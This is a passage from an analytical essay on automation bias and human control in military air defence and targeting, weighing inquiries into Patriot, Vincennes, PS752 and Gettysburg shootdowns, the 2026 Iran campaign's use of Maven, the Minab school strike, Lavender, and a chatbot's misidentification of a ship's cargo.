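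Nobody could die in any of the experiments, and the West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of a course for taking part. Fear might make a real crew more careful or less able to think, and the missile-planning study suggests that people under pressure sometimes forget the tools in front of them. The 8% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often trained officers would follow wrong advice in combat. There is better support for the more general finding that wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice, because it recurs among students and pilots in quite different tasks.

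These experiments also left out orders. Participants were free to ignore the machine, and nobody reprimanded them for being slow. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could adopt procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed such a procedure might approve the same wrongful engagement as one with automation bias, and training operators to question the machine better would not prevent it.

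## What happened when air-defence crews had minutes or seconds?

Most of the crews who have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft were expecting an attack, whereas volunteers in a laboratory know that no missile is coming. Several crews also had faulty equipment or had learned to fire early. Official inquiries have reconstructed some of these shootings, and the causes differ. American soldiers in Iraq in 2003 trusted a machine that had misidentified an aircraft, while American sailors in the Persian Gulf in 1988 misread data that were largely right.

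### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq was descending towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried it with identification friend or foe (IFF), got no answer and fired. Their missile killed both airmen.

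The air-defence crew had about a minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). This conflicts with ARI's figure for the shooting of less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The British figure deserves more weight because the inquiry had the jet's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

The crew had a minute to decide, which was probably long enough to wait. The inquiry concluded that if they had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had drilled them on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

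The software mislabelled the Tornado partly because its definition of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide. The descending aircraft matched that broad definition. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed it to the types Iraq was known to have.

IFF should have prevented the shooting. The Tornado's IFF equipment had passed a check before take-off, but it had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and the cockpit may have shown no warning. The battery had never loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

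US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed the rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes of the shootdown.

After the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared its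 supposed target, it turned on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Commanders had added the standby step to give people more control, but with that step in place, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

Central Command's public summary instead blamed operators at two batteries and a command centre, who all took the jet for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each site's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the centre then ordered two launches. The summary didn't explain how the operators had mistaken a jet for something much faster, but Hawley's account does. If he is right, the same interference may have caused false readings on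 both batteries' radars, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

The two accounts also differ on discipline, but both may be accurate. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight, while Central Command announced that it would punish nobody.

Hawley had expected accidents like these. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely. When it entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to carry out every step. The Army came out of that war very confident in the system, and then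 reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, and after the 2003 shootings one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything.

Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes an Army Research Laboratory assessment that likewise traced the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Hawley took part in that assessment, so it isn't independent support for his view. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both found that the Army had taught operators to trust the software.

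The board recommended giving operators more control, fixing IFF and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also found that air-defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The British recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

According to Hawley, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added checks before firing, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews to question the system's labels. But it didn't make the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In later tests of Patriot software, crews still made similar mistakes, especially when events didn't follow the script. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre had described the underlying problem as "23 hours and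 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian warplanes also used. The Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship was one of the first to carry the Aegis combat system. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), Aegis worked correctly. Its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack.

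The Navy's 1988 investigation found that the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat. That is several times longer than the Patriot crew had. But he was also directing a surface battle, and the aircraft didn't answer the ship's radio warnings.

The altitude data were correct, but the people reading them got them wrong. But one operator did receive a genuine military IFF code, which he attributed to the wrong aircraft. The investigation thought the code probably came from an Iranian warplane on the ground, because his query was still aimed at the airfield after the airliner had left.

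The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The Stark never fired at the jet or its missiles. That missed threat would have made another seem both more likely and more terrible to the officers of the Vincennes, so they would have needed less evidence before firing.

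The case counts against the view that more human control prevents wrongful engagements. People identified the aircraft, discussed it and approved the launch, but their judgment was less accurate than the data in front of them. Whether Aegis would have fired on the airliner in its fully automatic mode depends on the rules the crew had set. A rule written for fast, low missiles would probably not have triggered a launch against a climbing airliner, but one as broad as Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile might have.

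The display may have made the mistake more likely. Operators had to compare successive altitude figures to work out whether an aircraft was climbing. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the investigation and recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The Navy also began a research programme on decisions under stress.

### Ukraine International Flight 752, 2020

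On 8 January 2020, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran denied responsibility for the crash for three days. Then Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, couldn't reach his superiors, and had ten seconds to decide.

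Hajizadeh commanded the force that fired, and a very short decision window made its mistake look more excusable. A ten-second window may explain the first shot, but the unit fired a second missile about 30 seconds later, so the operator had more time to reconsider before that one.

Iran's civil aviation authority gave a fuller account in its final report of March 2021. The unit had moved its launch vehicle and failed to realign it with north, so its radar showed aircraft more than 100 degrees away from their true direction. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from somewhere else. The operator's message didn't reach the command centre, and he fired without the permission his orders required. More time would have helped only if he had used it to compare the aircraft with the airport's departures or to get a message through.

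In June 2021, a Canadian forensic team reported that it had found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. It put much of the blame on senior Iranian officials, who had left the airspace open to airliners while expecting American retaliation. The operator may have had no control over how few seconds he had, but his government had hours to decide whether to close the airspace for the night. Closing it would have removed almost all the harmless aircraft that a nervous crew could mistake for missiles.

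### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members of the first jet ejected just before the missile reached it, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

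Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the background from the Navy's investigation. The strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Navy expected. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours. The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When the two jets appeared, the crew first labelled them "unknown" and then mistook them for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles.

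The belief that no friendly aircraft were in the air was a major cause of the shooting, because it made anything that approached seem very likely to be hostile. IFF should have corrected that belief, but the cruiser's equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working. They therefore took the lack of a reply as evidence about the aircraft rather than as a sign that their own equipment had failed. The Tornado's crew had also been unaware of their fault. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and regained it only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

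The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. They also found that he had little grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Both findings matter for judging human control because the information that would have saved the jet was scattered among people and systems, and nobody put it together in time.

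Time also ran short after the launch. A jet crew radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A crew that can abort an interceptor in flight has a second chance to decide, with even less time, but it can use that chance only if it suspects a mistake.

Much of the cause came before those minutes. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and took no part in planning that day's attack. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge a doubtful decision strongly enough.

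The Navy relieved the captain of command about a month later. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. TWZ quotes a Navy officer as saying that the IFF problem affected other ships too. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, so other crews may also have relied on IFF that worked less well than they thought.

### The 2026 war with Iran

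On the third day of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, Kuwait shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

The evidence points to a fighter rather than the missile battery that phrase suggests. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, describes videos that appear to show a fighter attacking from close enough to see its target. A former F/A-18 pilot told him that one accidental launch was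 conceivable but three were not. Central Command has confirmed that Kuwait fired, but when it announced an investigation, it had not said how or why.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft, including drones, lost or damaged by early October. It attributes only three of them, all F-15Es, to friendly fire. On 4 December an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). No friendly ground battery or warship is known to have caused any of the confirmed losses, so they provide little evidence about automated air defence.

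Pilots can also misidentify aircraft by sight. Newdick recalls that in 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, after the pilots misidentified them.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

Patriot and Aegis do nearly the same job and offer their crews nearly the same choices, but the Army and the Navy have used them differently. Kahn and colleagues compare them to illustrate how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias.

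| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying aircraft and missiles | By hand or automatically | By hand, or with separate automatic rules that the crew can switch on singly or together |
| Human approval | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Human veto | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |
| Official preference | Automatic mode by default, in guidance from 2002 | Decisions by people |
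| Who identifies a contact | The battery's crew, sometimes with weak links to other units | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode |
| Training | Before 2003, repeated drills and trust in the software | Responsibility rests on the crew, and equipment may fail |

The most useful technical difference may be that the Navy's rules can be applied separately. For example, an Aegis crew can have the system send IFF queries automatically within a chosen area and do the rest by hand. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence what happens next.

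The mode alone did not determine how much people thought for themselves. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The British account of the Tornado incident is consistent with this, since it says the Patriot crew launched the missile. Human approval added little because the crew had only the label and a missing IFF reply to go on.

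The Navy's scepticism about IFF did not always make its crews slower to fire. A 1991 training manual warned that IFF might be faulty and advised getting friendly aircraft to look at a contact that didn't reply. But if time was short, the rule was that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Crews who had been warned to distrust the equipment then had to act as if a missing reply were proof. The rule set a threshold for firing in words, and it left the people in the aircraft to bear the risk of a broken transponder.

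Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk. When they published in November 2024, they could cite one lethal failure by an Aegis crew. A month later, the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets. The comparison can't show which approach is safer, because warships and land batteries face different threats and track different numbers of friendly aircraft, and two or three shootings under each approach are too few to compare.

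Hawley suggests another standard, that of organisations such as air traffic control and nuclear submarine crews, which do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong, and keep looking for small errors before these grow. He wrote in 2017 that Patriot units had never met that standard. Sailors knew about the Gettysburg's faulty IFF for weeks without the right people hearing of it, which suggests that a warship can fall short too.

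### Successful interceptions

The Patriot force that killed three airmen in 2003 also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Commanders had feared chemical warheads, so a miss could have done great harm.

Patriot units also held their fire against another six Iraqi missiles because of where these were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Patriot therefore stopped all nine missiles that it tried to stop, out of 15 in the two groups combined. Its success rate against the missiles it tried to stop is the fairer measure of the weapon, since shooting at a missile that is about to hit empty desert wastes an interceptor.

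Israel's military has usually put Iron Dome's success rate at around 90% of the rockets that the system tries to intercept, not of all those fired.

Interception figures can also be wrong. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army at first reported that Patriot had been very successful against Iraq's Scud missiles, but outside scientists who studied the engagements disputed this. Eight years later, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the two sides' methods. An explosion near a missile doesn't prove that the interceptor destroyed the warhead. The 2003 figures are more credible because other sensors observed eight of the nine engagements well enough to confirm them.

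The Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times by the end of 2024, according to a chart in the Gettysburg investigation that Air Force Times cites. No Houthi missile is known to have hit an American warship in that period. Some of those missiles would have missed anyway, and automation was only part of the defence, but crews could hardly have done the tracking and calculation by hand in the time they had. A fair account of automated air defence has to include the sailors it saved, though nobody can count them.

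### Why a list of disasters gives no error rate

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make them. Lists of disasters give an unreliable count of errors and usually omit the number of chances.

The errors that become public tend to be those that destroy aircraft and kill people. Hawley mentions several anecdotal reports of near misses by Patriot crews in 1991. The Gettysburg wrongly engaged two jets and shot down one, so a list of aircraft shot down would include only one of the two errors. Missed threats are even easier to overlook, because a ship that fails to stop a missile is usually recorded as a victim of enemy action.

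The second number is harder. Patriot's two wrongful engagements in 2003 give very different rates, depending on what they are a share of:

| Two wrongful engagements as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 11 engagements | 18% |
| All 41,000 coalition flights | 0.005%, or one in 20,500 |
| All times that a Patriot unit could have observed a friendly aircraft, if there were two million | 0.0001% |

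In *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, Hawley (2008) calls the 18% figure unacceptable. The Defense Science Board instead stressed the number of possible observations, which it put in the millions, given some 60 Patriot units and so many flights.

None of the three rates would apply to another war. The first would have been much lower if Iraq had fired more missiles. The second includes flights made after the Air Force had barred Patriot crews from firing without permission, when aircraft were in much less danger from Patriot. Because there were only two events, one more or one fewer would have changed every rate by half.

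A list of disasters is least useful for deciding whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force carries out 900 engagements in automatic mode, of which eight are wrongful, and 100 with human approval, of which two are wrongful. Automatic mode would account for 80% of the disasters on the list, but its error rate would be 0.9%, compared with 2% for the engagements that a person approved.

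Even those rates could be misleading, because crews tend to use automatic mode when they have the least time. The machine's advantage would be larger than it looks if the automatic engagements were harder, and smaller if they took place during heavy raids, when nearly everything in the sky was hostile. A fair comparison would require giving people and machines the same contacts and the same time to decide.

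The inquiries are much better evidence about how errors happen. A missing IFF reply contributed to the loss of both the Tornado and the Super Hornet, and poor communications left the Patriot crew and the Iranian operator to decide without information that others had. Hawley similarly says that specialists in his field can predict quite well what kinds of mistake people will make with an automated system, but not how many or when.

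## Why are people rushed when nothing is incoming?

In a planned bombing campaign, the military chooses the time pressure. This pressure can build up when software proposes targets faster than staff can check them.

### Review time per target

If several teams share a target list equally,

time per target = number of teams × time available / number of targets

According to Keating, 1,000 targets were struck on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. A single team working through them in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. One team working day and night would have had about four minutes for each.

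The table adds some invented numbers of teams and an invented month of preparation.

| Targets | Time available | Teams on duty | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 hours | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 13,000 | 38 days | 1 | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 24 hours | 10 | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 | 24 hours | 42 | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 30 days | 10 | 7 hours |

The Pentagon hasn't published how many people reviewed the Iranian targets or how long they took. The 86 seconds therefore measures the workload, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the time anyone spent.

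Extra teams allow longer checks, but giving every target an hour would take 42 teams working around the clock, or about 125 teams on eight-hour shifts. Extra teams also don't give more time to the person who approves the targets. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a three-star commander usually approves American targets. A commander who considered 1,000 targets individually in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, however many teams had prepared the files. In practice, the commander would have to approve many of them earlier or rely on the staff's work.

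Starting earlier helps more. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the United States chooses fixed military sites in advance, from lists it has compiled over decades. With a month to prepare, ten teams could spend seven hours on each of 1,000 targets. But a building may have changed use since it was checked years ago, so someone has to look again. Albergotti describes a human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. In 48 hours, the ten teams would have 29 minutes per target, which might be enough to compare a recent satellite image with an old one.

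Once a campaign is under way, new targets keep arriving, which can rush reviewers even if nobody orders them to be careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software proposes 60 targets an hour and ten teams each take half an hour to check one. The teams clear 20 an hour, so after 12 hours 480 targets are waiting. The commander can leave the waiting targets alone, triple the number of teams, or cut each check to ten minutes. Shorter checks are the easiest choice because they keep the campaign at its pace without extra staff, and any added errors may not come to light for weeks.

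Faster software could also give people more time to check. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. A military could reassign some of the people it no longer needs to gather and sort information, and have them check it instead.

The Pentagon did the opposite with its work on reducing civilian harm. It had assigned about 200 people to this work, and ProPublica reports that about 90% of that effort was gone by the time the war began. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, cut its team from ten people to one, then refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. These advisers didn't approve targets, but former staff said the advisers would have mapped where civilians were and updated the no-strike list, which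 names off-limits places such as schools and hospitals.

### What Maven does

Maven began in 2017 as a project to search drone footage with computer vision. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over. The system that US forces used in Iran does much more. Klare draws on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and his account and The Washington Post's together give roughly this sequence:

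1. Maven takes in radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence.
2. It combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
3. It suggests targets, gives their coordinates and ranks them by importance.
4. It finds the unit best placed to attack each target, and proposes weapons and a direction of attack.
5. An officer selects a target and a plan on the screen.
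6. After the attack, it reviews damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

The officer's selection counts as human approval, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. But the software can draw up a new list soon after each attack, so people may still be checking the previous list when the next one arrives.

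Maven is used within an older process, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets along with the no-strike lists. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders for particular units. Maven shortens at least some of these stages.

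Whether automation causes errors depends on which work it shortens. Stanley said commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. Not having to copy coordinates from one program to another probably prevents mistakes, but spending less time finding out what a building is used for is likely to cause them. Cooper said AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds, without distinguishing between these two kinds of work.

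Reports also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which Palantir connected to Maven in late 2024. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One describes it as an interface that helps users work with Maven's other parts, and states that it doesn't recommend targets directly. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. No public record identifies which part of the system proposed which target, so the claim that a chatbot chose 1,000 targets is weakly supported.

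The same caution applies to the system as a whole. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that Maven found the target, or only that it displayed a site already on the list.

There is better evidence that the software made the pace possible. Craig Jones, who studies the role of military lawyers in war, told Fortune (2026) that without AI the opening strikes would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out that way. This is one expert's judgement, but it fits what American officers said about the system. The officers also had a military reason to go fast, because an enemy hit quickly and repeatedly has less chance to strike back or repair its losses, though that reason is much weaker for a building on an old naval base than for a missile launcher.

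### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Parents were arriving to take their children home because the bombing had begun. Abdollah Karyanipak, who had come for his sons, aged 7 and 8, told The Washington Post that he heard three or four large explosions. Both boys died. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, while The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children.

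The school building had once been part of a base belonging to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and that it had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. Some maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013, according to ProPublica.

The American target database still listed the site as military. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains this database, in which each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. The Decoder summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation into how the entry went uncorrected:

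- In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool.
- That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders.
- Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.
- The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on typing by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

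Officials gave the Post different accounts of what the planners thought they were hitting. One person said the building was on the list as a factory and had been approved for attack. Another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. A third described "some confusion" about why the building was on the list.

The planners may also have been warned. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that messages in the databases flagged intelligence on possible Iranian targets as severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

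American procedure offered one more chance to catch the mistake through target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also asked for vetting.

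The evidence for these points varies in strength. Satellite images establish the building's history. Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. President Trump suggested, without evidence, that Iran might have been responsible. The account of the 2019 note comes from reporting on an investigation that the Pentagon has not released, and the claim that warnings were bypassed rests on anonymous sources.

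### The unpublished investigation

Within days, a military investigation preliminarily found that the United States had carried out the attack, two officials told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). The Pentagon then gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted findings in April, and CENTCOM kept them.

An official investigative report therefore exists, but by mid-July the Pentagon had neither published it nor called it final. On 2 July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame. Some two dozen Democratic senators wrote to demand an unclassified account. On 13 July, lawmakers again called for the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A Defense Department official told CNN that the investigation was continuing. Trump said he didn't think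 there could be "a conclusive report".

CNN's sources also said that leaders had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Another official said that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. In either case, CENTCOM shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, so people who were still choosing targets in Iran couldn't use it to avoid a similar error.

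Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that Palantir upgraded Maven anyway, so that it rechecks its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This could catch an entry that conflicts with newer information elsewhere in the system, but it would not have found the 2019 note unless someone had also connected the tool that held it. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing entries with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person.

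### Did the pace or the old data cause the strike?

Defense One argues that Maven let the targeting process move faster than people could validate it. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that, given the speed and scale of the campaign, older targets may not have been rechecked. Another said the volume of data could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working at CENTCOM. According to Klare, CENTCOM's preliminary assessment found that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

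But Klare writes that it is unclear whether AI played any role. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed "human error in wartime". Amnesty International USA noted that Anthropic's chief executive had said he didn't know whether or how the military used his company's software to select targets in Iran.

Defense One also infers excessive speed too readily from an unchecked entry. Staff had reviewed the building several times over the years, presumably without the pressure of war, and still had not corrected the entry. The bypassed warnings are much better evidence that haste mattered, because they suggest that commanders knew the data were old and chose not to spend time on them.

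Albergotti's sources blamed people and old data. They said analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information that AI would probably have caught. Even Iranian business listings included the school. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not been on a target list before Maven. If he is right, officers planning the attack with paper maps might have hit the same building.

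The claim that AI would have caught the error is weaker. According to Albergotti, software that compares satellite images would have examined the site only if a human reviewer had noticed something odd and asked for a comparison, and nobody has established that anyone did. Software working from the same old entry might have repeated the mistake. Maven also identified objects less accurately than human analysts did, according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Military Times.

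The two explanations are compatible. The old entry explains how the school came to be on the list, and haste may explain why it was still there on 28 February. "Human error" covers both the analyst who didn't update a record and the commander who set a pace at which nobody would check it, and these errors have quite different remedies.

A basic check would not have taken long. If searching public maps and listings took five minutes per target (an invented figure), checking 1,000 targets would take 83 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for each of ten teams. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, so the shortage of time on the first day doesn't fully excuse the missing check.

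Commanders went ahead despite the warnings, and in doing so also accepted an error rate they could not know. One school among 1,000 targets would make wrongful engagements 0.1% of the targets struck that day. This is a minimum, because news organisations reported that other civilian sites were destroyed, and nobody has published a check of the full list.

Maven's records could largely settle the dispute. They might show when the school entered the list, whether the software recommended it, what warnings appeared beside it and how long each reviewer kept the file open. Until the Pentagon releases such details, both the claim that AI erred at Minab and the claim that it had no involvement remain unproven.

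Advocates of Maven claim more broadly that AI makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence for this. But a rise in deaths doesn't by itself show that the software was to blame, because other things changed too. ProPublica reports that the Trump administration let lower-level officers authorise lethal force, widened the categories of targets and carried out many more strikes.

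### Lavender

Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza raises a different problem because its targets were people. Lavender searches records for suspected members of Hamas. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported a 10% error rate and "rubber stamp" approvals. According to early reports, soldiers had only seconds to decide on each strike.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Even if that description is accurate, soldiers could have treated Lavender's output as a list of targets. The rule also doesn't show how long analysts spent examining each target.

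Kahn and colleagues call the claim about seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. This brief remark in a footnote can't settle how long reviews took, but it suggests an explanation other than haste.

In an invented example, software at a strict setting lists 2,000 people and is wrong in 40 cases (2%). At a looser setting it lists 10,000 people and is wrong in 1,000 cases (10%). Hurried reviewers of the longer list catch a tenth of the mistakes, which leaves 900 people wrongly listed. Reviewers with plenty of time catch half, which leaves 500, still far more than the 40 left by the strict setting with no review.

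If commanders chose the looser setting knowing its error rate, they had accepted that 10% of the identifications would be wrong before any review began. A longer review would still have been worthwhile. But an inquiry that examined only how long reviewers spent on each target would miss the more important decision, which was the choice of setting, and might blame a junior soldier for an error rate that a senior officer had approved.

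It is well established that Israel used software to recommend targets in Gaza. The 10% figure and the hasty approvals come from reporting that the military disputes. Keating writes that reliance on Lavender contributed to the high number of civilian deaths. That is plausible, but estimating how many deaths resulted from that reliance would require records of which strikes followed a wrong identification.

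### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported a case in which its sources said the AI itself made the mistake. During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an incorrect intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

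The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers know to be careful with an answer when they can see it came from a chatbot, but in the usual format the same answer looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. An officer who receives it has no obvious reason to ask for the evidence, particularly if many other reports are waiting. CNN also found that the military had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

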